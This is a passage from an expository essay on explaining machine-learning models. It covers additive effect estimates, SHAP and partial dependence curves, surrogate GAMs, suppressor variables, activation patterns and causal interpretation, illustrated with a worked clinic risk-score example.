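Algorithms don't always disagree this much. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, fitted additive models to California house prices in four different ways, three with neural networks and one with boosted trees. The curves agreed closely where data were plentiful and diverged only at extreme values. Di Cecco takes this as evidence that the data largely determine the effects, except for strongly correlated inputs such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, where the agreement may come as much from the methods' shared tendency to produce smooth curves as from the data. The comparison covers a single dataset, so it doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues.

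### Whether the ambiguity disqualifies effect estimates

A critic can use this to argue that effect estimates are not explanations. If several sets of effects produce the same predictions, there seems to be no reason to call any one of them the explanation.

When the several sets of effects belong to one function, it is enough to choose a convention and state it. In the clinic's second model, for example, smoking adds 8 points at age zero and 18 points at age 50. Both figures describe the model correctly, and either is informative to a reader who knows which age it refers to. It is a mistake to report "the effect of smoking" without saying at what age or in what population.

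Some recent models build a convention into training, so users don't have to purify the effects afterwards. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) does this for neural networks, and *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) does it for trees. In the second paper's experiment, the tree model's effects varied less than those of a neural additive model when the researchers retrained both on five resampled versions of the data. The researchers attribute this to the convention, but the two models differ in many other ways that may also have contributed.

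No convention determines which model to use when different models fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several such models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes further and approximates the set of all GAMs of a given form whose loss (error plus penalties for complexity) is below a chosen limit, typically 1% above the best. Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

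An analyst can then report a range for each effect. In a dataset on diabetes, glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least, so that conclusion holds whichever good model the analyst uses. Other details of the curves are much less certain. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen had a sudden dip. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models and found the dip in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards in the same place. Only about 0.012% of the data fell in that part of the curve, so even a huge change there made almost no difference to the loss.

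The same method lets users ask for a curve they like. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a model in which risk always falls as blood pressure rises, they found one in the set within 0.04 seconds. This is useful to a doctor who has good reason to expect that pattern, but anyone who later reads the curve should know that the doctor's expectation helped shape it. The range depends on the chosen loss limit, and Zhong and colleagues admit that there may be too many possible model forms for a person to take in.

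The rival models matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how oxygen absorption relates to the risk of death, but they don't make a patient's score any harder to explain. Once a hospital adopts one of the 10,000 models, a patient whose measurement falls in the narrow range with the dip can learn exactly how many points it took off her score. If the hospital had picked another model that predicts just as well, the same measurement might have added points instead.

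## Additive summaries of models that are not additive

That patient can get an exact answer only because the hospital's model is additive. Analysts often produce the same kinds of curves and lists for random forests and neural networks, whose predictions include interactions. The case against calling effect estimates explanations is strongest for these models, because a sum of one-input effects has no separate term for an interaction.

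Suppose smoking does more harm to the clinic's older patients, and the formula becomes

score = 20 + 0.5 · age + 8 · smoker + 0.4 · (age − 50) · smoker

The patients are the same as before, with age and smoking unrelated, so the average score is still 47. Each year of age now adds 0.9 points for a smoker and 0.5 for a non-smoker. Interventional SHAP uses these values for two patients aged 60:

| Known inputs | Smoker | Non-smoker |
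|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 |
| Age only | 53 | 53 |
| Smoking status only | 53 | 45 |
| Both | 62 | 50 |

For the smoker, age adds 6 points if it enters first and 9 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7.5. For the non-smoker, it adds 6 or 5, so its SHAP value is 5.5. The main effect of age is 6 for both. The interaction is 62 − 53 − 53 + 47 = 3 for the smoker and 50 − 53 − 45 + 47 = −1 for the non-smoker, and SHAP assigns half of it to each input.

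Both lists still add up to the patients' scores, since 47 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 62 and 47 + 5.5 − 2.5 = 50. But they no longer show how a score would change if a patient were different. If the smoker were 50, her score would fall by 9 points to 53, although the SHAP value for her age is only 7.5. The other 1.5 points come from smoking, whose SHAP value would fall from 7.5 to 6 even though she still smokes.

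### Three kinds of summary curve

SHAP values describe one case at a time. To summarise a whole black-box model, analysts often draw one curve per input, using one of three common methods.

The first is partial dependence, the average prediction when every case gets the same value of one input:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = E[ f(xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) ]

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the other inputs. If every patient at the clinic were 60, the average score would be 53, so at 60 the curve for age is 6 points above the overall average. The curve rises by 0.6 points a year, but no patient's score rises at that rate, because 0.6 is the average of 0.9 for the quarter who smoke and 0.5 for the rest.

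Like interventional SHAP, partial dependence can feed the model unrealistic combinations of inputs when inputs are correlated. Accumulated local effects (ALE) largely avoid this. The method divides the input's range into narrow intervals. For the cases in each interval, it averages the change in prediction when the input moves from the interval's lower end to its upper end, then adds up these averages from left to right to give the curve. For the clinic, the ALE curve for age also rises by 0.6 points a year. If 10% of 30-year-olds and 40% of 60-year-olds smoked, it would rise by 0.54 points a year near 30 and 0.66 near 60, while partial dependence would use the overall share of smokers at every age.

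The third method is to fit a surrogate GAM to the black box's predictions and read the GAM's curves. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, tested whether such curves describe the black box or only the data it was trained on. They simulated data without interactions and trained two neural networks on them, one much larger than the other. A GAM trained directly on the data had a typical error of 0.02, against 0.14 for the large network and 0.46 for the small one. The surrogate's error was 0.12 for the large network and 0.46 for the small one, and the two surrogates' curves differed visibly. Since a GAM could have fitted the true curves almost perfectly, the surrogates' errors must have come mostly from the networks. This is good evidence that a fitted surrogate can describe the model, including its mistakes.

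With interactions, the additive summary's accuracy depended on the data. In predicting bike rentals, a network had an error of 0.38 and its GAM surrogate had an error of 0.98, which fell to 0.60 when the surrogate could include functions of two inputs. Summed partial dependence curves had an error of 1.00, about the same as the plain surrogate. But on data about pneumonia patients and on FICO's loan data, the plain surrogates predicted the real outcomes as well as the networks did, so the hospital or the lender could have used the GAM instead of the network.

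### Effects that cancel out

An additive summary can also fail to show that an input matters a great deal. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In the first, an input's SHAP value can be zero because its main effect and its share of the interactions have opposite signs and cancel out.

For example, if the interaction in the clinic's formula were doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, a 30-year-old smoker would score 27 and a 30-year-old non-smoker 35, though this is not medically plausible. Smoking adds 6 points to the smoker's score if it joins first and subtracts 6 if it joins second. Smoking's SHAP value is therefore zero, although she would score 8 points more if she did not smoke.

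The second way concerns partial dependence. Liu and Hiabu simulated an outcome from three independent inputs:

Y = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃) + noise

The average of x₃ is −1, so 1 + x₃ averages zero, and the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat. Yet x₁ strongly affects individual cases. When x₂ is −2, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 lowers the outcome by 8 if x₃ is 0 and raises it by 8 if x₃ is −2. All the models that Liu and Hiabu fitted to these data gave a nearly flat curve for x₁. The curve is correct as an average, but it does not mean that the models ignore x₁.

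### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test of how much of a real model such summaries miss. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For a new case, they read the height of each input's curve, add the heights to a constant, and compare the total with the black box's prediction. They fit only the constant, so a clever fitting procedure can't make up for a poor explanation.

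Their score is R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always giving the average, and negative for anything worse.

Partial dependence and ALE produce curves, but SHAP gives a separate number for each case. Selbæk and Hammer therefore sort the cases into 20 bins by the input's value and average the SHAP values in each bin. At the clinic, a quarter of the 60-year-olds have a SHAP value of 7.5 for age and the rest have 5.5, so the average is 6, the same as with partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer treat LIME similarly, after multiplying each local slope by the input's distance from its mean.

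They warn against testing SHAP values by averaging the neighbours' totals to predict a new case. Each total equals the prediction for that neighbour minus the average prediction, so made-up SHAP values would pass this test if they had the right totals.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, no additive summary has a smaller mean squared error than

f_add(x) = E[f(X)] + Σ (PDⱼ(xⱼ) − E[f(X)])

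The proof relies on the functional ANOVA. With independent inputs, setting everyone's age to 60 gives the same average prediction as selecting the people who are 60, so the centred partial dependence curves are the main effects. The remaining interactions are uncorrelated with every function of one input, so changing the curves can't reduce the error from leaving the interactions out.

For the clinic's new formula, the best additive summary is 47 plus 0.6 points for each year of age above 50, plus 6 for a smoker or minus 2 for a non-smoker. It gives the 60-year-old smoker a score of 59 instead of 62, and the 60-year-old non-smoker 51 instead of 50. If the standard deviation of age is 12 years, it reproduces 94% of the variance in the scores, which is the most any additive summary can reproduce.

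A GAM surrogate fitted to enough data would produce the same curves. As Selbæk and Hammer point out, explaining a complex model with one-input curves therefore loses the same information as using an additive model instead. However, the complex model still uses the interactions to make its predictions.

### Results on real and simulated data

Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, with four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They trained each on 20 random splits of each dataset. As a check, they shuffled the heights along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong values. The average R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence and from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP, so a high score requires curves with roughly the right shape.

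The table gives their averages on real data. In the second column, each curve could be stretched or shrunk by a fitted factor. The last column gives the AUC for real outcomes on the eight datasets where these are yes or no. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the curves | R², curves simply added | R², curves rescaled | AUC for real outcomes |
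|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. It did very slightly worse on all five synthetic datasets with independent inputs, as the theory predicts. The advantage on real data therefore seems to depend on correlations between inputs.

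When inputs are independent, no additive explanation of a model can have a higher R² than the sum of its partial dependence curves. The correlations in the real data remove this guarantee, and other methods had a higher R² in 48% of the comparisons. So if partial dependence reproduces a model badly, an analyst can't conclude that the model has many interactions, because the curves themselves may be the cause.

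Selbæk and Hammer suggest rescaling the curves to test for this problem. Rescaling made almost no difference when the inputs were independent. When every pair of synthetic inputs had a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the R² of partial dependence by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests. They suspect, but did not test, that neural networks extrapolate wildly to unrealistic combinations of inputs, whereas tree models' predictions stay within the range they learned.

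They also say that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data. Their averages suggest a much larger loss for partial dependence, whose R² on the real datasets rose from 0.702 to 0.805 with scaling. They had already excluded one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that it dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence of the failure they warn about in their theory.

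The black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, a GAM fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since users could keep the more accurate black box and still learn most of what a GAM would have shown them.

But the figures also support the opposite conclusion. The rebuilt predictor does about as well as the GAM because both contain only additive effects. The black box does better because of interactions, which its curves leave out, so the curves don't explain the part of the model that justifies using it. The GAM's curves account for its entire score of 0.900. The differences in score are small overall, since a linear model on the raw inputs scored 0.883.

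### Wrong explanations with high scores

An additive summary can fit well on average and still be far off for particular people. The clinic's summary reproduces 94% of the variance, but it gives a smoker aged 80 a score of 71 when the formula gives 80. That patient has the most reason to ask for an explanation, and the summary leaves out 9 points of her score. This error illustrates Rudin's argument that an approximation must be wrong somewhere.

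A high R² doesn't prove that a surrogate attributes effects to the right inputs either. With the same spread of ages, and smoking unrelated to age, the journalist's surrogate would have an R² of about 0.90, even though it adds 6 points for carrying a lighter.

Selbæk and Hammer ran a control that raises a similar worry. They replaced the explanations with the black box's average prediction at each value of each input, and rescaled the resulting curves. These averages mix an input's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it, yet their R² of 0.781 was only slightly lower than the 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP.

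The test also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information over forty inputs and still score well. Because the test only adds up one-input curves, an explanation can't score higher for describing an interaction correctly.

Some established measures have worse problems. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to explanations or shuffled their curves, then checked whether each measure rated the intact version better. Their own measure did 96.7% of the time, about as often as the best existing measure. But two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the damaged version better about two times in three. The infidelity measure usually rated a shuffled curve better than the original.

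### Models built to keep interactions readable

Training the black box to have fewer interactions can make additive summaries more accurate. Di Cecco measures interactions by swapping one input between two cases. For a smoker aged 60 and a non-smoker aged 50, the clinic's new formula gives scores of 62 and 45, a total of 107. If they swap ages, the scores are 53 and 50, a total of 103. The difference of 4 comes entirely from the interaction, because an additive formula would give the same total before and after the swap.

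Di Cecco penalised the square of this difference while training a neural network on California house prices. A light penalty removed 91% of the interactions and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378, but removing nearly all of them raised it to 0.470. On a smaller wine dataset, a moderate penalty improved accuracy in all ten runs. Much of the interaction in a black box may therefore be unnecessary. If so, simple curves could describe a slightly different network almost exactly.

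Other recent models keep the interactions in a form people can read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an input several curves and uses simple conditions on the other inputs to choose between them. In the clinic example, age could have one line for smokers, rising 0.9 points a year, and another for non-smokers, rising 0.5. The smoker aged 60 would get 9 points for age and 6 for smoking, and the total would be exactly 62.

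These lines show how the score would change at any other age. A change in smoking status is harder to follow because it also moves the patient to the other age line. If a non-smoker aged 60 started smoking, the score would rise by 12 points, but the graph for smoking would show only 8. The model's designers call the missing 4 points a hidden jump, and mark such jumps on the graphs with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction. In their model of bike rentals, changing the hour from 6 to 7 a.m. involves a hidden jump of between 36 and 334 rentals.

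On 24 datasets, this kind of model was never clearly less accurate than an EBM without input pairs, but an EBM with pairs was clearly more accurate than it on 11. This kind of model used about eight extra curves on average, while the EBM with pairs used about 15 heat maps. The conditions are not entirely stable. When the researchers refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each dataset, the conditions for 71% of the features involved the same inputs all five times.

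Which input gets the extra curves is also partly a matter of convention. The clinic could instead use a separate effect of smoking for each age group, and the smoker aged 60 would then get about 5 points for age and 10 for smoking.

The same ambiguity affects the additive experts of Xiong and colleagues, in which the contribution of age may depend on whether the patient smokes. To prove that the model can imitate any GA²M, they assign each interaction entirely to one of its two inputs, and they could have chosen either. The edges of the band on each graph are firm limits on an input's contribution, even for patients unlike any in the training data. But the graphs don't show the effect of changing one input, because the change can alter the contributions of all the others.

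Xiong and colleagues let users choose how additive the model should be. They measure additivity as the share of the variance in each input's contribution that is explained by that input's own value, averaged over the inputs. On California house prices, their usual setting had an error of 0.451, close to the 0.443 of XGBoost, another black box built from boosted trees. But the inputs' own values explained only 56% of this variance on average. Forcing the model to be fully additive raised the error to 0.582, so on these data most of the accuracy gained over a GAM required giving up readable curves.

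Liu and Hiabu replace sums of effects with products. In a simple product model, smoking might multiply the score by 1.2 at every age, adding 7 points to a score of 35 and 10 to a score of 50. A reader could then describe the interaction in one sentence, even though smoking doesn't add a fixed number of points. Liu and Hiabu's method adds and subtracts several such products, and a reader can read each input's factor in a product from a one-dimensional curve, up to a constant. In the simulation where the ordinary curve for x₁ was flat, these separate curves showed its effect.

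The product model works best when the real pattern is multiplicative. On data about social mobility, it had an error of 9.48, while the tree-based models, including an EBM, had errors between 17.65 and 21.71. But the product model was the best interpretable model on only 5 of the 27 datasets.

The individual products can also mislead. In a model of California house prices, the first product had high values at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. It therefore predicted high prices in the inland desert at the longitude of Los Angeles and the latitude of the Bay Area, and a second product subtracted the excess. Liu and Hiabu add that different sets of products can fit the same data about equally well, so the factors aren't unique.

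## Whether an effect shows that a feature is informative

The best possible linear regression may give a large coefficient to an input that has no association with the outcome. A reader who assumes that an input with a large effect on the prediction is related to the outcome can therefore be wrong, even when the model's effects are exact and unique.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* sets out the classical definition, in which a suppressor has no correlation with the outcome but improves the fit when added to a regression. It does this by removing noise from another input.

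### A perfect model with a misleading coefficient

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example. The outcome y and the input x₂ are independent, and the other input is

x₁ = y − x₂

In other words, x₁ is a measurement of y that x₂ has spoiled. Suppose y and x₂ both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

- x₁ has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2
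- the covariance of x₁ with y is 1
- the covariance of x₁ with x₂ is −1
- the covariance of x₂ with y is 0

The best linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with both inputs. This gives two equations:

2w₁ − w₂ = 1

−w₁ + w₂ = 0

The second equation makes the coefficients equal, and the first then makes both 1. The model predicts x₁ + x₂ = (y − x₂) + x₂ = y, which is always correct. With x₁ alone, the best coefficient is 0.5, which leaves half the variance of y unexplained. With x₂ alone, a model can do no better than always predict the average, yet x₂ has the same coefficient as x₁ in the full model.

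Haufe and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to allow for a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Suppose the normal reading is 100 plus half the patient's age, and a clinic scores patients by how far they exceed it:

score = pressure − 0.5 · age − 100

With a reading of 140, a 40-year-old patient scores 20 and a 70-year-old scores 5. If the average age is 50, age contributes +5 to the first score and −10 to the second. The disease is equally common at every age, but a reader might take these contributions to mean that growing older protects people from it.

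*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example involving sex. If a disease marker's normal level differs between men and women, a good model will correct for sex, and a clinician who sees this correction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

Ignoring small coefficients doesn't solve the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a version in which both inputs contain noise. The coefficient of the suppressor, x₂, divided by that of the informative input, x₁, is −c · s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are the noise's standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the suppressor's coefficient is 2.4 times the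 size of the other. However, that ratio depends partly on the inputs' units. If the inputs are ranked by how much their contributions vary between cases, x₁ always comes first in this example, though x₂ can come close.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues base a general argument on these cases. They say that a method for scoring features by importance has the statistical association property (SAP) if

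xⱼ receives significant non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

A method can have the SAP and still overlook informative features, because the property only requires that the features it marks as important be associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues call the SAP necessary for most purposes people have in mind, but not sufficient. For example, a method can give importance to the cigarette lighter without violating the SAP, because the lighter is associated with disease, though it doesn't cause the disease.

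Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use explanations usually take the SAP for granted. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good one because it gives weight to something unrelated to the disease that it is only correcting for. A scientist who looks for new hypotheses in a list of important genes may spend money on a gene that only helped to remove noise from the measurements of another. A hospital that looks for something to treat gains nothing by changing a suppressor, because the change has no effect on the outcome. They also worry that a method will repeatedly highlight a useful suppressor until users believe the suppressor itself is informative.

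Linear regression lacks the SAP because the best model of x₁ and x₂ is unique and gives x₂ a coefficient of 1. This differs from concurvity, where several sets of effects fit about equally well. More data would only make the misleading coefficient more precise. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the point to GAMs, whose curves can slope steeply for an input that has no association with the outcome. Choosing a model with few inputs doesn't prevent this problem, because the model may need the suppressor.

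The usual reading is safe if the inputs are independent. Each coefficient in a linear regression then equals the input's covariance with the outcome divided by the input's variance, so an unrelated input has a coefficient of zero. According to Haufe and colleagues, people who read linear models and GAMs this way implicitly assume independence, so interpretable models share a basic limitation with post-hoc methods.

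SHAP doesn't solve this problem. Suppose y and x₂ are both 1, so x₁ is 0. Interventional SHAP returns the model's effects, so it assigns the whole prediction of 1 to x₂ and nothing to x₁. If the variables are normally distributed, observational SHAP gives each input 0.5. Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many popular methods and found that LIME, partial dependence and counterfactual explanations also give importance to suppressors. The methods that gave suppressors no importance all used the correlations in the training data.

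### Why removal tests miss the problem

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by removing a feature that it rates as important and checking whether the predictions get worse. There are several ways to remove a feature. One can replace it with its average, shuffle its values among the cases, or leave it out and train the model again. For the model x₁ + x₂, which starts with no error, the mean squared errors are:

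| Method of removal | Error without x₁ | Error without x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffle | 4 | 2 |
| Leave out and retrain | 1 | 0.5 |

Whichever method is used, removing x₂ harms the model's predictions half as much as removing x₁. An explanation that gave x₂ no importance would therefore look unfaithful, while one that gave it a lot would pass. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests miss the same problem that the explanations do.

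The tests do measure whether a feature helps prediction. If a clinic stopped recording age, it would find it harder to tell which blood pressure readings were abnormal, and its predictions would get worse. But this doesn't show that age is related to the disease.

### Informative alone or with other inputs

One could reply to Haufe and colleagues that the coefficient of x₂ is correct, because the model does add x₂ to its prediction, and that a reader who wants to know whether x₂ is associated with the outcome should look at something else. Wilming and colleagues (2021) likewise separate the features that influence a model, which for a linear model are those with non-zero coefficients, from the features associated with the outcome. In the example, x₁ and x₂ both influence the model, but only x₁ is associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete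 unused features needs to know which features influence the model.

They are less sure that the model "uses" x₂ in any ordinary sense, because its output always equals y, which is independent of x₂. If something in the world raised x₂ by 1, x₁ would fall by 1 and the prediction would stay the same.

But this is only true of changes in the world. In discussing SHAP, Janzing and colleagues distinguished a person's real characteristics from the values entered into a program. When a patient gets a year older, her blood pressure normally rises by half a point, so her score doesn't change. But if a clerk overstates her age by a year, her score falls by half a point. The coefficient for age correctly describes the effect of the clerk's mistake.

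The coefficient is also right about the data, because x₂ is uninformative about y only when x₁ is unknown. Among cases with x₁ = 0, for example, y always equals x₂. Among patients with a reading of 140, the younger ones are more likely to have the disease. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressor depends on the outcome in this conditional sense, and that models use the dependence to predict better. A regression coefficient compares cases that are alike in every other input, so one should expect it to reflect this association.

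The SAP counts only what a feature reveals by itself, which causes trouble when inputs interact. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an outcome that depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign:

y = sign(s₁ · s₂), x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The suppressor is x₃, which a model can use to remove the disturbance d from the other two inputs. The proposed method, PatternLocal, assigns importance to x₁ and x₂ but not to x₃, which seems right. However, x₁ and x₂ are also individually independent of y, because knowing one signal does not help predict whether the other has the same sign. Read literally, the SAP would therefore rule out assigning importance to any of the three inputs.

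This matters for one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues discuss, where a disease depends on a complex interaction among unknown genes that a model might detect when classical statistics could not. Some of those genes might have no individual association with the disease, and a method with the SAP would have to ignore them. Wilming and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that complex settings need clearer definitions of importance. The SAP is a sensible requirement for claiming that a feature is related to the outcome by itself, but it is too narrow to define what makes a feature informative.

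### Activation patterns and PatternGAM

In 2014, Haufe and a different group of colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models called the activation pattern:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The activation pattern shows how much an input differs, on average, between cases whose predictions, ŷ, differ by one unit. This is the opposite direction from a coefficient, which shows how much the prediction changes when the input changes by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed.

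In the minimal example, ŷ equals y, so the covariances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the pattern is (1, 0). For the blood pressure score, the pattern is 1 for pressure and 0 for age, so on average, patients who score one point higher have a blood pressure one point higher and are no older or younger.

Clark and colleagues extend the idea to GAMs with a method called PatternGAM, which works as follows:

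1. Fit an ordinary GAM.
2. For each input, find the covariance between its contributions and the model's total on the link scale, and divide by the variance of that total.
3. Because the size of the curves is arbitrary, which makes these numbers hard to interpret, fit a separate logistic regression for each input with the height of its curve as the only predictor.
4. Redraw the curve after multiplying it by the coefficient from that regression and adding the regression's constant.

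The new curve is a rescaled version of the old one, so it may be stretched, flattened or turned upside down. In the blood pressure example, the line for age would become flat. The method can also flatten the curve of an informative input. This can happen when the input's association with the outcome is U-shaped but its curve in the full model is a straight line, because rescaling cannot turn a line into a U. Missing such an input is consistent with the SAP, which allows a method to miss informative features.

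Researchers test these methods on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images for which they know the right explanation. Each image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, partly hidden by noise. A classifier has to sort the images into two classes, and the right explanation consists of the pixels in the shapes. In some versions, the noise is smoothed. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors by making them correlate with pixels in the shape.

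Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM did significantly better on this benchmark than popular explanation methods and the usual reading of a GAM. They scored each method by the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance it assigns would have to move to lie entirely on the right pixels. They adapted the measure so that it doesn't penalise a method for missing some of those pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues report similar success for PatternLocal, which adapts activation patterns to explain single predictions of a black box.

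These results are good evidence that the methods find informative pixels, but not that they describe the classifier. The benchmark counts a background pixel as a wrong answer even if the classifier uses it to cancel noise, so a perfect account of the classifier's calculations would lose points.

### The cost of the remedy

For an ordinary linear regression, an activation pattern contains almost no information about the model. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, so an input's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. The pattern therefore lists each input's covariance with the outcome, divided by the same number for every input, and an analyst could rank the inputs the same way without fitting a model.

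Gjølbye and colleagues insist on using the prediction in the formula because using the outcome "would explain the task, not the model". This matters when the model isn't the least-squares solution. Suppose a penalty on large coefficients changes the model x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 0.5x₂, which equals y − 0.5x₂. The pattern for x₂ is now −0.5/1.25 = −0.4, a sign that the model has removed only half the disturbance. A reader can't see this from the coefficient of 0.5, which doesn't show what the right correction is.

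But a pattern can't explain individual predictions. The patients aged 40 and 70 have the same blood pressure, and the older patient's score is 15 points lower only because of her age. The coefficient for age explains this difference, but the pattern can't, because it gives age a value of zero.

A pattern can also assign importance to an input that the model doesn't use. The activation pattern for the clinic's original formula is positive for cigarette lighters, although the formula has no term for them. Observational SHAP values have the same drawback.

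Patterns may even leave out something a doctor needs to know when checking a model. Suppose a second hospital adopts the blood pressure score, but in its population the normal reading is 125 at every age. An 80-year-old with a reading of 145 is 20 points above normal but scores only 145 − 40 − 100 = 5. A doctor who saw the coefficient of −0.5 for age could ask whether that correction suits the new patients, but one who saw only the first hospital's pattern, which is zero for age, would have no reason to ask.

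On the other hand, a coefficient can make a fair correction look like discrimination. Suppose an employer uses a test that underrates one group by 5 points, and its hiring model adds those 5 points back. The model's coefficient for group membership is 5, but if the groups are equally able, the model gives them the same average score and the activation pattern is zero. A regulator needs the coefficient to find out whether the software uses group membership, and the pattern, or simply the two averages, to find out whether the groups receive different scores on average.

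It therefore makes sense to report both and look at where they disagree. Clark and colleagues do this for the COMPAS data and for a model that predicts deaths from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. In the hospital data, Clark and colleagues single out three kinds of feature:

- A classical suppressor affects the model's predictions but is not informative about mortality by itself.
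- A negative suppressor is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* defines this type as an input whose coefficient has the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome.
- An "indirect cause" predicts mortality by itself, but the model doesn't use it once it has the other inputs.

The comparison can support the first two labels but not the third. In a regression that already includes smoking, carrying a cigarette lighter would have a coefficient of zero, but it would still predict disease by itself. It would therefore fit the description of an indirect cause even though it doesn't cause the disease.

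## Whether an effect shows a cause

Smoking, unlike carrying a lighter, does cause disease, but its coefficient can still be a poor guide to how smoking affects a patient's risk. Changing the smoking entry on the clinic's form from 1 to 0 lowers the score by exactly 8 points. The patient's actual risk would not necessarily be 8 points lower if she did not smoke, because that depends on how age, smoking and disease are connected in reality.

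The claim about the clerk is easy to support. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that interventional SHAP needs no knowledge of the causal relations between real-world features. But the claim about the patient depends on assumptions that we can't fully check from the records.

### Conditions for a causal reading

Researchers usually state these assumptions as a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the clinic, arrows run from age to smoking, from age to disease and from smoking to disease. The causal effect of smoking is

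E[disease | do(smoker = 1)] − E[disease | do(smoker = 0)]

where "do" means that somebody sets the value instead of just observing it. A regression compares people who happen to smoke with people who don't. The two comparisons agree if the other inputs meet the back-door criterion. These inputs must block every path between smoking and disease that begins with an arrow into smoking, and none of them may be an effect of smoking.

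Suppose the clinic's smokers have an average age of 56 and its non-smokers 48, and that the original formula gives the true risk. A regression on smoking alone gives a coefficient of 8 + 0.5 × (56 − 48) = 12, because the coefficient includes some of the effect of age. Adding age to the model brings it down to the correct 8. Adding other inputs can make the estimate worse. If 3 of the 8 points come from damage to the lungs, adding lung capacity could lower the coefficient to 5. That model might well predict better, so choosing the model by accuracy would then mean choosing the one that understates smoking's total effect.

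The same condition applies to curves. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Zhao and Hastie's 2021 result that a partial dependence curve estimates an input's causal effect if the remaining inputs meet the back-door criterion. In an additive model, that curve is the input's shape function plus a constant.

The model must also have the right form. If risk climbs steeply only in old age and smokers tend to be older, fitting a straight line for age can make the smoking coefficient include some of age's effect. The same may have happened with the race coefficient in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. A GAM's flexible curves reduce this problem, but a model with a single effect for smoking still assumes that the effect is the same whatever the values of the other inputs. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*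 makes the same point about regression in general.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when one coefficient meets all these conditions, the others in the same model may not. Medical papers often describe their patients in a first table and list the coefficients of a regression in a second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading every number in the second table in the same way. A small example shows why:

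x = c + noise

y = 2x + c + noise

A regression of y on x and c gives x a coefficient of 2 and c a coefficient of 1. The coefficient of x is its total effect on y. The coefficient of c is only its direct effect, which is how much y changes when c rises by 1 and x stays fixed. Raising c by 1 also raises x by 1, so the total effect of c on y is 2 + 1 = 3.

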